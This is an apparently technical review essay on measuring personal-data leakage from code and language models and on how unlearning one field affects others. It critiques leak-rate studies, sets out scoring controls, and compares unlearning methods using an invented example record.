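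The paper gives three figures for the overall benefit: an average fall in the direct leak rate of more than 50% in the abstract, a fall of up to 72% in the discussion, and a reduction in leakage of about 80% in the conclusion. The last figure matches the fall in the total leak rate of CodeLlama-7B and CodeQwen-7B with their best methods. For direct disclosure alone, the products in the table imply larger reductions with each model's best method, from 65% for AIXCoder-7B to 88% for CodeLlama-7B.

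### Had the models memorised these people?

These figures count what raters marked as leaks, but it is much less clear whether the models were disclosing anything they had learned. GPT-4 generated the fictional résumés for the study, so the developers of AIXCoder, CodeLlama and CodeQwen cannot have had them in their training data. Gu and colleagues do not describe training the models on the résumés before applying unlearning. They label the untreated models "zero-shot", the usual term for a model tested on a task without first being trained on it.

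The study they followed, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), did include such a step. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned two models on this material, going through it five times, before trying to make them unlearn any of it. They measured how much of each correct answer's wording a model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. The fine-tuned models had clearly learned about the invented authors, so there was something to remove. The scores before fine-tuning also show that a model could reproduce over a third of an answer's wording without ever having encountered the author.

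The usual standard for unlearning is a model trained without the forget set. If the code models were never trained on the résumés, each of them already met that standard, and AIXCoder's leak rate of 23.2% was already the correct result of perfect unlearning. The further drop to 10.4% would then reflect a change in how the model completes personal fields rather than forgetting.

Gradient ascent can produce such a change even in a model that has memorised nothing, because it makes the text in the forget set less probable whether or not the model had learned it. After gradient ascent on 4,500 functions about invented people, a model will probably fill in similar functions less often, including the 500 it was tested on. The outputs that return a variable or leave a value blank are what we would expect from such a model.

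The published examples also look more like guesses than memorized data. "123 Main St, Anytown USA" is a stock address used in many forms and tutorials, and the phone number given for Oliver Lee is a run of consecutive digits after the country code. The example of direct disclosure also describes an Oliver Lee, a software developer with the same birthday, 22 June 1995, but gives his address as 1234 Maple Lane, New York City. If both examples describe the same man, at most one of the addresses can be the one in his record, but the raters accepted both as leaks.

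Checking each output against the résumé would have removed the clear errors, but a match would still be weak evidence that the model had memorized the résumé. The Maple Lane address also appears in another published prompt, as Emily Brown's home. Two more of the invented people, Sarah Johnson and Michael Brown, both live at 234 Willow Street in Brooklyn, were born on 15 March and work as software engineers. GPT-4 evidently reused a small set of standard details. A code model trained on plenty of similar sample data could produce the same details and match the résumé without having learned anything about the person.

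Maini and colleagues had this problem with their own data. In a trial set of 50 authors that GPT-4 wrote from a simple prompt, most birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, with many in 1975, and book titles often repeated words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". They then chose the details themselves, including each author's birthplace, birth year and parents' occupations, and had GPT-4 write around them, which made the profiles much more varied. The repetitions in the résumés suggest that Gu and colleagues either did not take this precaution or did not take it far enough.

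Studies of real personal data find far fewer leaks. Niu and colleagues searched GitHub for the details that Codex produced, reviewed them by hand, and confirmed leaks for about 8% of their prompts. The untreated models in the résumé study apparently leaked three or four times as often, about people who do not exist. The two rates are not directly comparable because the prompts and models differ, but the gap is hard to explain if both studies counted the same thing.

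Researchers can count leaks more strictly even when outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, first had another language model reject placeholders and implausible values. They then searched GitHub's public code for each remaining value and kept only those with between 1 and 100 matches, reasoning that a string with more matches is unlikely to be one person's real data. Two of the researchers independently read the matching code to rule out test data and made-up examples. Oliver Lee's address on Main Street would almost certainly be rejected, probably at the first step.

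Another solution is to start from what a model has demonstrably memorised. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) identified 50,000 samples that code models had memorised from their training data before trying to erase them. A later fall in leakage can then reflect less disclosure of data the model had stored.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that invented résumés may not capture the complexity of real code, and suggest that their data may understate the privacy risk. The examples suggest that the data could also overstate it. If raters count stock values as leaks, the measured rate can exceed the rate at which a model discloses anyone's real details.

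The results are still good evidence about how code models complete personal records. Before unlearning, the four models with published or calculable rates gave unrequested personal details in response to about 12% to 15% of queries. Unlearning made such outputs much rarer on queries it had not used, though it modestly reduced the models' programming ability. The outputs also show that a model can withhold the requested field and still continue the list. If a model had memorised Marrow's record, that continuation could contain her real phone number and address.

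## Telling a remembered field from a guessed one

Suppose a model continues Marrow's profile and writes a phone number. A scoring method can check whether the number is hers. If it is, the output alone is not enough to tell whether the model remembered the number or guessed it.

### Scoring an output

Exact match counts a disclosure only if the output contains the true value character for character. It almost never counts a false value, but it misses "555 0142" when the record has "555-0142", unless the researchers remove spaces and punctuation first. An exact match also doesn't always show whose value it is. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) counts an email address as extracted if it occurs in both the output and the training data, whoever owns it. This suits a study of how much a model discloses overall, but a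 disclosure about Marrow must also connect the value with her. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) calls this linkability, and points out that a phone number in an unrelated context has nothing to tie it to its owner.

Partial match gives credit for fragments. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, use the score

`score = 1 − d / n`

where `n` is the length of the true value and `d` is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from it. Fragments can matter. The models they tested got a phone number's area code right about five times as often as the whole number, and an area code indicates roughly where someone lives. So does an email address ending in ".nl". But the score is a poor guide to harm. If the model gives a colleague's address, jon.pell@corbinfreight.example, instead of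 Marrow's, the score is at least 0.67 because the two share a domain. Her phone number with the last two digits wrong scores 0.75, and it reaches somebody else.

Human raters can recognise a reformatted number or a paraphrased address, but they can also accept anything that looks right, as Gu and colleagues' raters apparently did with placeholder values. A language model judge is faster but has the same weakness. In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025), researchers asked models about named people's sexual orientation, and a judge model labelled each answer as disclosed, refused, unavailable or ambiguous. The judge had no record to check the answers against, so it could easily label a confident invention as disclosed. Such a judge may also ignore fields the question did not ask for.

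Software that detects personal data has no record to check against either. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes running such a detector on outputs that matched training text. The detector ignores context and raises many false alarms, yet it found no personal data in those outputs. False alarms do not weaken a result of zero, but they would make any positive count hard to interpret.

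### Where the output stops

All these methods depend on how much text the researchers let the model produce. Suppose a query for Marrow's phone number gets this continuation:

```
555-0142
Address: 9 Tanner Row, Eastwick
Password: plum-Kettle-62
```

Luo and colleagues prompted models for a particular person's details and stopped the output after 15 tokens, which is usually enough for one email address or phone number. Here that limit would keep the phone number and perhaps the start of the address. The limit would not change the score for direct disclosure, but the results would miss the indirect disclosure of the password. Borkar and colleagues generated 256 tokens from their models and searched the whole output.

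A strict scoring rule can have the same effect as a short output limit. Wei and colleagues used two rules, one that accepts the right answer anywhere in the output and one that requires the output to begin with it. The stricter rule gives no credit when a model lists several candidates and a later one happens to be right. However, it would miss almost all indirect disclosures, since an unrequested field rarely comes first. It is better to keep the long output and use the same length for any comparison group, because longer outputs also contain more lucky matches.

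### A cross-field table

Once the full outputs are available, a table can show which queries reveal which fields. Let

`L(i, j) = (queries for field i whose output contains the true field j) / (all queries for field i)`

The diagonal entries, where `i = j`, are the rates of direct disclosure. The others are rates of indirect disclosure. This way of arranging results is not an established metric.

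In this invented example, a researcher asks a model for three fields about each of 100 people, giving only the person's name. Each row covers 100 queries.

| Query for | Output contains email | Output contains phone | Output contains address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | **20%** | 12% | 6% |
| Phone | 3% | **15%** | 10% |
| Address | 2% | 2% | **8%** |

Testing only the requested field would give the diagonal's average of 14.3% and miss 35 other disclosures in the 300 outputs. It would also miss that the model discloses addresses more often when asked for a phone number (10%) than when asked for an address (8%). A query for an email address often reveals the phone number, but the reverse is rare. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned each field mainly from the one before it.

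The table does not give the leak rate. The top row adds up to 38 disclosed fields, but some outputs may contain two or three of them, so there could be anywhere from 20 to 38 leaking outputs. The researcher has to count these outputs separately. Cells for fields that the prompt supplies should stay blank.

### How much of the answer is already in the prompt

The 20% in the first cell might say little about memory, because many email addresses are easy to work out from a name. Luo and colleagues built a test around this problem, which they call cue-resistant memorisation. For a prompt `p` and a true value `s`, they define the overlap as

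`c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|`

Here `LCS` is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share, and `|s|` is the length of the value. The comparison ignores capitalization and punctuation, and for phone numbers it uses only the digits. For email addresses, the overlap is the length-weighted average of the overlaps for the parts before and after the @ sign, excluding the ending (such as ".com").

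The prompt "name: Ilse Marrow, email:" contains all ten letters of "ilsemarrow" in order, but shares only a two-letter run with the 13 letters of "corbinfreight", the other part of her email address, so the overlap is (10 + 2) / 23, or 0.52. If the prompt also names her employer, the overlap is 1. Her phone number has an overlap of 0 with either prompt. But if the prompt included the company's fax number, 555-0143, it would contain six of the seven digits in her phone number, and the overlap would be 0.86.

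The test then counts correct answers only among prompts whose overlap is below a chosen threshold τ:

`HR(τ) = share of correct answers among prompts with c(s, p) < τ`

Luo and colleagues applied it to about 49,000 people in 32 languages whose name, email address and phone number occurred together in mC4, a public collection of web text. They tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each prompt gave either a name alone or a name and one other field, in one of three wordings. These are the totals for the largest model, with about 146,000 prompts in each row:

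| Prompt supplies | Requested field | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Email | 81 |
| Name and phone | Email | 91 |
| Name | Phone | 0 |
| Name and email | Phone | 12 |

The smaller models had similar or lower success rates. Of the 172 correct email addresses, 143 were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign usually followed the person's name closely. For languages in other scripts, the models succeeded only when the name was in Latin letters. Luo and colleagues found that the digits of the correct phone numbers were already in the email addresses given in the prompts. Prompts written in English raised the success rate for email addresses from 0.06% to 0.11%, mostly by producing more Gmail addresses. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" steered the models towards "gmail".

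When the largest model was instead given the 100 tokens that preceded each item in training, it correctly completed 527 email addresses and 118 phone numbers. But the average overlap was 0.90 for the emails it got right and 0.50 for the rest. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension already in the prompt. Success fell almost to zero below an overlap of 0.5. The best candidates for real recall are the few exceptions in the detailed results, including a Belarusian email address with no overlap and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20.

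The most informative comparison used 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training set. At each level of overlap, the largest model completed the details in these examples about as often as it completed those of people in its training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that cues in the prompt explain reported leakage better than memorisation does.

That conclusion is narrower than it seems, because Luo and colleagues tested only models that are small and old by current standards. They looked at what the models had learned in their main training, not in fine-tuning on private data. They also used only the models' outputs, and did not use the weights to search for better prompts.

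The overlap measure also has weaknesses. If a prompt names Marrow's employer, the test discards her email address as too easy to guess, even if the model has memorised it. Low overlap makes a guess less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can guess some fields without any shared letters. Wei and colleagues found that models, including ones that had never trained on the biographies in question, could often infer a person's nationality from their name.

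### The studies in dispute

Kim and colleagues designed the prompts that supply one or two known fields so that people could check whether a model would reveal their own data. They tested OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and street address occurred together in the Pile, a large public text collection used in its training. The model gave five times as many correct email addresses when the prompt included a phone number as well as the name. It gave more than twice as many correct phone numbers when the prompt included another field.

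Luo and colleagues found almost no such gain for email addresses (81 against 91). The difference may come from the data. The developers of garak, a testing tool that now includes these prompts, note that signatures in business emails often list name, email, phone and address together. A model that had memorised such signatures would more easily produce the email address after the phone number. The developers also warn that a model can produce a matching value by coincidence.

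As a control, Kim and colleagues compared the probability the model gave to a person's true value with the probability it gave to someone else's value after the same prompt. The true value was more probable on average for every kind of field, though the difference was not statistically significant for universities. This control works poorly for email addresses, because "ilse.marrow" is more probable than "jon.pell" after Marrow's name even if the model has never processed her record.

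Their result for phone numbers is harder to explain as guessing. They used the model's weights and the records of 128 other people to tune a numerical prefix for the prompt. When a plainly worded prompt supplied a person's other three fields, the model gave the right number for 0.0047% of people. With the tuned prefix, it did so for about 1.3%. Tuning on other people's records could teach a model the format of a phone number, but could hardly teach it a stranger's digits. A low success rate with ordinary prompts may therefore be due more to the prompts than to what the weights store.

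Subramani and colleagues report a much higher rate from preceding text. Pythia-6.9B, another model trained on the Pile, reproduced 13.6% of 483 real items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses (numerical addresses of computers). They did not remove items that the preceding text gave away, so the model may have copied some of them. In Luo and colleagues' test on the Enron emails, GPT-J, also trained on the Pile, completed 0.95% of the addresses. The gap is too large to attribute to cues alone without a test, and the choice of items probably matters too.

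Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, come closest to a reply, though they discuss memorised text in general. They agree that a correct output proves little by itself, but reject the view that extraction is unreliable evidence. In their approach, researchers take the probability that a model gives to a true value and compare it with the probabilities for similar material outside the training data. With `N` such controls,

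`p = (1 + controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)`

Suppose 999 people outside the training data have account entries like Marrow's. If only four of their phone numbers score at least as high as hers, `p` is 5/1,000, and a guess is an unlikely explanation. If 300 of their email addresses score at least as high as hers, `p` is about 0.30, and the test doesn't show whether the model remembered her email or guessed it.

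This comparison matters most for short items such as email addresses and phone numbers, which are closer to ten tokens long than to 50. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 50 tokens from Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on passages written after the training data, was 1.84%, about a quarter of that. For 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

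By this standard, the comparison with people outside the training data supports Luo and colleagues more strongly than their overlap threshold does. But Cooper and colleagues also stress that failing such a test is not evidence against memorisation, since another prompt might succeed. Luo and colleagues therefore showed only that their prompts detected hardly any memorisation in these models, which may have memorised more.

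Memorised text may also be impractical to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably extract only 12.3%.

### Controls that settle the matter

The cleanest control for guessing is a random value. If the last four digits of each phone number are random, any guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, however good the model is at spotting patterns. If each test covers 500 people, guessing would get two or more endings right in only about one test in 800. This works as long as nothing in the prompt reveals the digits. Researchers have to plant the records before training, so the method cannot show whether a model has memorised a real person's email address.

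A model retrained without the record, which is the standard of success for unlearning, is also a control for fields that are not random. Researchers give it the same prompts as the original model. If it gets a field right, it must have guessed the field or learned it elsewhere. For fine-tuning, a similar check takes less compute. Borkar and colleagues added email addresses to their fine-tuning data once each, after checking that the models did not already output them in response to the same prompts before fine-tuning.

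That check can't exclude guesses based on patterns learned during fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses became extractable only after later training on other text. When they removed the later passages with matching names and trained again, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. The later names mattered, but researchers would have to retrain the model without the address itself to establish that it was recalling the address and not building it from those names.

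The third option is to ask the same questions about people outside the training data. It needs no second model, but the two groups have to be alike. If people in the training data mostly use company addresses and the others mostly use Gmail, the comparison measures that difference as well.

Wei and colleagues' models allow all three controls. The email addresses, birth dates and long identifiers in the biographies are random, each model has a matching baseline trained without the biographies, and the researchers left some randomly chosen biographies out of every model's training data. The baseline models' success with nationalities shows why each field has to be compared separately.

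In the cross-field table, that means subtracting a baseline from each cell. Suppose the model, when asked for an email address, also gives the right one for 15% of people outside the training data, but never gets their phone number or street address right. The first cell, for email addresses, then falls from 20% to 5%, while the 12% beside it, for phone numbers, stays the same. Email addresses seemed the most exposed, but they have the weakest evidence of memorisation on the diagonal. The phone numbers that came out with them were probably remembered.

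### When a guess does harm

Marrow may not care whether the model remembered her phone number or guessed it correctly, because a stranger gets the same information either way. *PANOPTICON* (2026) lists inference among the forms of privacy leakage that do not depend on memorisation. The distinction matters for the remedy, because removing her record prevents the model from recalling the number but not from guessing it.

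A wrong value does not disclose Marrow's data, but it can still cause harm. If the model gives the wrong street address, someone looking for her may turn up at a stranger's door. A wrong value can also be partly right, such as the correct street with the wrong house number.

Some wrong guesses are also easy to correct. Someone who gets "i.marrow@corbinfreight.example" from a model can try a few other common patterns and see which messages do not bounce. A wrong password is usually less useful, because many systems lock an account after several failed attempts. Whether the model has memorised the real value therefore matters much more for a random password than for an email address, where a plausible guess may be nearly as harmful.

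## What happens to the other fields when one is unlearned

Suppose Marrow asks her employer to remove her password from a model that has memorised her whole account entry. The employer puts the password in the forget set and does nothing about her other fields. Her email address and phone number could then be harder or easier to extract, or about as exposed as before. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, though mostly for other people's data and seldom for other fields of the same record.

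### The four main objectives

Unlearning is usually further training with a different objective. Let `p(y | x)` be the probability the model gives to answer `y` after prompt `x`, and `p₀(y | x)` the probability it gave before unlearning. `F[…]` and `R[…]` are averages over the forget set and the retain set. Each method adjusts the weights to make one of these quantities as small as possible:

- gradient ascent: `F[log p(y | x)]`
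- ascent with descent on the retain set: `F[log p(y | x)] − R[log p(y | x)]`
- ascent with a KL penalty: `F[log p(y | x)] + R[KL(p ‖ p₀)]`
- negative preference optimisation (NPO): `−(2/β) × F[log σ(−β × log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)))]`

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they are identical. The function `σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)` maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. Details vary between papers. For example, *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a KL version that also includes the normal training loss on the retain set.

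Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. NPO takes smaller steps as the answer becomes less probable. Each NPO step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by `2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)`, where `r` is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability, `p/p₀`. The multiplier starts at 1, but its decline can be slow. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the step for a password that has become a million times less probable is still 40% of the gradient ascent step.

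Suppose the forget set contains one example, the question "What is Ilse Marrow's password?" with the answer "plum-Kettle-62". The four objectives then act on these tokens:

| Text | Ascent | Ascent and descent | Ascent and KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password | less probable | less probable | less probable | less probable, in shrinking steps |
| The question, including her name | context only | context only | context only | context only |
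| Her email and phone number | no term | no term | no term | no term |
| Answers in the retain set | no term | more probable | close to original predictions | no term |

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) defines the forget positions as the tokens that the forget loss covers. In a question-and-answer pair, these are normally the answer tokens. But if the company pastes in the whole account entry and applies gradient ascent to every token, it also lowers the probability of her email, phone number and address, and of the labels in front of them.

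### Why fields with no term in the loss still change

The same weights produce every field, so a step that makes the password less probable can also change the phone number's probability. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to move the weights to increase it fastest. Let `g_password` and `g_phone` be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For one small gradient ascent step of size η,

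`change in log p(phone) ≈ −η × (g_password · g_phone)`

The dot is the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. In that case, unlearning the password also makes the phone number less probable. If the product is near zero, the phone number's probability changes little, and if it is negative, the phone number becomes more probable.

Forgetting can therefore spread to other fields in the same record or to the same field in other records. If the unlearning step mainly disrupts how the model processes Marrow's name, the model will get worse at recalling every field in her record. If the step mainly disrupts how the model answers questions about passwords, the model will also lose her colleagues' passwords but may still recall her phone number. Asking only for her password can't distinguish these cases, because the model loses it in both.

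The output to a password query can also change even if the model's recall of the phone number is unchanged. Probabilities must add to 1, and none of the four objectives specifies where the password's lost probability should go. Suppose that after the label "Password:" the model originally gave a probability of 0.9 to the password and 0.02 to skipping it and listing her contact details. If the password's probability falls to almost nothing and the alternatives keep their proportions, the probability of skipping rises tenfold to 0.2. A password query would then reveal her phone number much more often. Gu and colleagues reported a similar shift in the share of leaks, although the number of indirect disclosures fell.

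### Forgetting that spreads

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether unlearning some details affects others, covering 19 unlearning methods. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on questions about personal details in the Enron emails. Every question was worded "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]". They then put 20% of the personal details in the forget set and asked the model about details both inside and outside it.

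| Model | Listed details disclosed | Unlisted details disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.53% overall | 14.53% overall |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Ascent and descent | 0.24% | 0.43% |
| Ascent and KL | 12.20% | 13.13% |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Answers shuffled between questions | 30.73% | 28.33% |
| Retrained without any of the details | 0.02% overall | 0.02% overall |

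Gradient ascent suppressed the unlisted details as thoroughly as the listed ones. The KL penalty prevented most forgetting in both groups, and training on shuffled answers doubled disclosure in both. Even with 5% of the details listed, gradient ascent and NPO reduced disclosure to below 1% in both groups.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the model forgot each unlisted detail by the fall in that detail's log-probability. They compared this fall with the dot product between the detail's gradient and the gradients of the forget set, the same quantity as in the formula above. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the details predicted forgetting less well, with a correlation of at most 0.36. A person's position in the network of who emailed whom did not predict it (−0.05).

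The formula predicts these correlations, but a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half the variation in forgetting. The questions may also have exaggerated how far forgetting spread, because they all had the same wording and the retain set contained only news. A model could therefore achieve the objective by failing at every question of the form "Tell me the…". Chen and colleagues recovered over half the details with a little fine-tuning, which suggests that gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the answers.

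Forgetting did not always spread. One unlisted email address, which belonged to someone with unusually strong connections to the people in the forget set, had a forgetting score of −3.74. Unlearning made this address more probable, by a factor of about 42 if the logarithms are natural.

Chen and colleagues also tested 424 questions about the birth dates and birthplaces of the 200 invented authors in Maini and colleagues' dataset, about two questions per author. Gradient ascent reduced disclosure from 42.45% to zero for both listed and unlisted facts. If the random split put one author's birth date in the forget set but not the birthplace, the experiment includes the comparison that matters for Marrow. But Chen and colleagues treated every fact as unconnected to the others and did not report such pairs separately.

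### Suppression that exposes other data

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, found that protecting some phone numbers could put others at greater risk. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, which contain 27,450 instances of phone numbers. They then measured each number's exposure, a score that rises as the model ranks the true number higher among possible numbers. The model had memorised 93 numbers by their threshold. They treated the 22 most exposed as those a developer might realistically discover.

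They looked for "privacy neurons", the individual units in the network whose activity contributed most to producing the 22 numbers, and set about 400 of them to zero. This method does not use any of the four objectives.

| Phone numbers | Average exposure before | After | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 targeted | 22.36 | 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All 93 memorised | 16.13 | 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
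| 27,357 not memorised | 8.62 | 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

The 93 memorised numbers include the 22 targets, so the six that became more exposed were all among the other 71. When Wu and colleagues used all 93 to locate the neurons, none of the 93 became more exposed, but 842 numbers outside that group still did. With only about ten neurons switched off, 36 of the 93 became more exposed. With more than 2,500 switched off, none did, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, nearly doubled.

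Wu and colleagues found that average exposure fell in every group, and that among the numbers the model hadn't memorised, falls outnumbered rises by 23 to 1. Their name for this effect, the privacy seesaw, suggests that risk moves from one person to another rather than falling generally with some exceptions. Almost any change to a network will raise some scores and lower others, and a count of rises doesn't show how many numbers became extractable. The six memorised numbers are more worrying, since they were already at risk.

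Borkar and colleagues found that removing data and retraining, without editing the trained model, can also expose new data. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on encyclopaedia text with Enron email addresses inserted and gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts from random web text. They then removed from the fine-tuning data every address that appeared in the outputs, and fine-tuned the original model again. The same prompts now extracted addresses that had not appeared before. They needed four rounds of removal before the prompts extracted no more addresses. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

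Two fine-tuning runs on identical data can produce slightly different models, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. The models trained after removal revealed more new addresses than these controls in every comparison. The original model had already assigned these addresses relatively high probabilities, so they were close to being extractable. The prompting method may explain part of the effect, because the researchers recorded only the model's most probable continuation. An address ranked second would not appear until the one ranked first was gone.

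In a separate experiment, adding more addresses to the fine-tuning data generally made the existing ones easier to extract, in one case about seven times easier. Adding or removing other people's data can therefore increase a person's exposure.

### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies seem to disagree, but they removed data in different ways and counted different things.

| | Chen and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Borkar and colleagues |
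|---|---|---|---|
| Method | further training with 19 objectives and data changes | switching off neurons | fine-tuning again without the data |
| Unit | one personal detail | one phone number | one email address |
| Measure | correct answers to direct questions | change in each number's exposure | addresses output after fixed prompts |
| Effect on other data | average disclosure fell under gradient ascent and NPO | average exposure fell, some numbers rose | new addresses appeared |

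The averages reported by Chen and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues both show that suppressing some personal data usually suppresses similar data too. Both studies also found exceptions, in which similar data became more likely to be disclosed. Chen and colleagues reported one as a curiosity, while Wu and colleagues made theirs the main finding. The formula for a single step allows both results because the dot product can be positive for most items and negative for a few.

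The exposures that Borkar and colleagues found are different in kind, because a better unlearning method would reproduce them. Unlearning methods aim to match the result of retraining without the removed data, and that retraining itself causes the exposures. A company can therefore remove one person's data correctly and still make someone else's address extractable.

None of the three studies reported whether unlearning one field of a record changed the other fields in that record. Two fields in Marrow's entry are attached to the same name and often appear on the same page, so they are more closely linked than the data of most pairs of strangers. Unlearning one field could therefore affect others in the same record more than the averages suggest.

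### The closest tests on fields of one person

To test this link directly, Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on questions about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They then put the occupations of 256 people in the forget set and the same people's majors in the retain set, to be preserved.

They compared two methods that change the model's internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal state on forget-set text towards a single random vector:

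`forget loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²`

Here `h(x)` is the internal state at a chosen layer, `u` is the random direction and `c` sets its length. Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, lets the states differ but is designed to make them useless for predicting the next token. Its forget loss measures the statistical dependence between the state and that token, and is zero only when the two are independent.

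Both methods reduced accuracy on the occupations almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. RMU also reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, whereas PINT kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU's settings did not close the gap. RMU probably reduces accuracy on the majors because it forces questions about different people into the same internal state. Questions about the majors contain the same names, so the model can no longer distinguish those people when answering those questions either.

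This is the clearest evidence that unlearning one field can destroy another in the same record, but doesn't have to. However, a field with eight possible values is much easier to guess than a phone number, and the majors were protected by being in the retain set. A company that wants to remove Marrow's password is unlikely to retrain the model on her phone number to preserve it.

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark for the same problem in models that process images as well as text. They fine-tuned the models on invented profiles with portraits, unlearned one type of attribute for 5% of the profiles, and asked fill-in-the-blank questions about the remaining attributes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy was lower for the profiles with an unlearned attribute than for other profiles in 12 of 15 comparisons (five unlearning methods, each tested on three types of attribute). For example, after gradient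 ascent on short text attributes such as employer or residence, accuracy was 40.6% for those profiles and 54% for the others.

They conclude that facts about the same person are harder to preserve than facts about others, but their tables don't support this as a general rule. On the other two models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy was higher for facts about the same person in all 30 comparisons, 15 for each model. The tables also give accuracy after unlearning rather than the drop from before it, so the differences may partly reflect which questions were easier to begin with.

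Both benchmarks also give a method a higher score if the model still answers questions about the person's other attributes. In Lin and colleagues' profiles, those attributes include birth date, salary, residence and medical conditions. A method would therefore score higher if the model still disclosed a woman's medical condition after she asked a company to delete the name of her school, even though she might be dismayed to learn of the disclosure.

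### An experiment that would settle the question

Neither of these studies checked whether a question about the forgotten field brought out another one. An experiment could do so with records like Wei and colleagues' planted biographies, which include random fields. The researchers would divide the people into four groups:

| Group | Password | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| A | in the forget set | in neither set |
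| B | in the forget set | in the retain set |
| C | in the forget set | in the forget set |
| D | in neither set | in neither set |

They would then ask the model for every field of every person, keep the full outputs, and fill in the cross-field table from the previous section for each group before and after unlearning. They would do the same with a model retrained without the forget set.

If group A's phone numbers became harder to extract than group D's, forgetting would have spread to another field within the same record. If group D's passwords also disappeared, forgetting would have spread to the same field in other people's records. How often password queries reveal phone numbers would show whether unlearning had increased indirect disclosure. If that rate rose while the results of direct phone queries stayed the same, the model would only have become more likely to output numbers it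 had already memorized.

Tests of unlearning should include some people with a single fixed record and others with varied ones, because the effect on other fields may depend on how the model reaches them. If the model reaches the phone number through the email address, unlearning the email address could block the phone number for someone who starts with only the name, but someone who already has the email address could still use it as a cue. If the name leads directly to both fields, the phone number is more likely to remain retrievable.

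### Finding the weights that hold a field

Unlearning would be easier to confine to one field if researchers could find the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where the data was stored. They divided 1,200 invented profiles into six groups and let the text about each group update only the 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group. Then they ran existing unlearning methods on three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

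One measure of whether an unlearning method changes the right weights is the probability that a randomly chosen weight assigned to the forget set has a higher change score than one outside it. Chance gives 0.5. On email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method, a variant of NPO, scored 0.515 but still suppressed the addresses well. A method can therefore stop a model from giving an answer without specifically changing the right weights. A version of ascent and descent that was given the correct weights in advance scored 0.915, suppressed the addresses about as well or better, and did less damage to the model's general ability.

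Boglioni and colleagues also report that some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of field, so they always used different types. A company could face this problem if it wanted to delete Marrow's password while keeping its model's knowledge of other accounts. Their design also can't separate her password from her phone number, because all the fields in a profile share the same weights. Giving each field its own weights would allow the design to test single-field unlearning.

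Other researchers have tried to locate personal data in models that nobody had set up in advance for that purpose. In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2026) identified circuits, which are groups of components that work together to produce personal data, and edited them to reduce the recall of leaked data by up to 65%. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) traces knowledge about people in image-and-text models to the early and middle layers. If a model stores the facts about a person together, though, finding them is not enough to remove one without affecting the others.

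### Remedies

Chen and colleagues propose deliberately using the way unlearning spreads from one item to others. They average the gradients of all the personal data to be removed, rank each item by the dot product of its gradient with that average, and run gradient ascent only on the highest-ranked items. After they unlearned the top 10%, an attacker who fine-tuned the model recovered 32.19% of the details, about the same as after unlearning a random half of the data or all of it.

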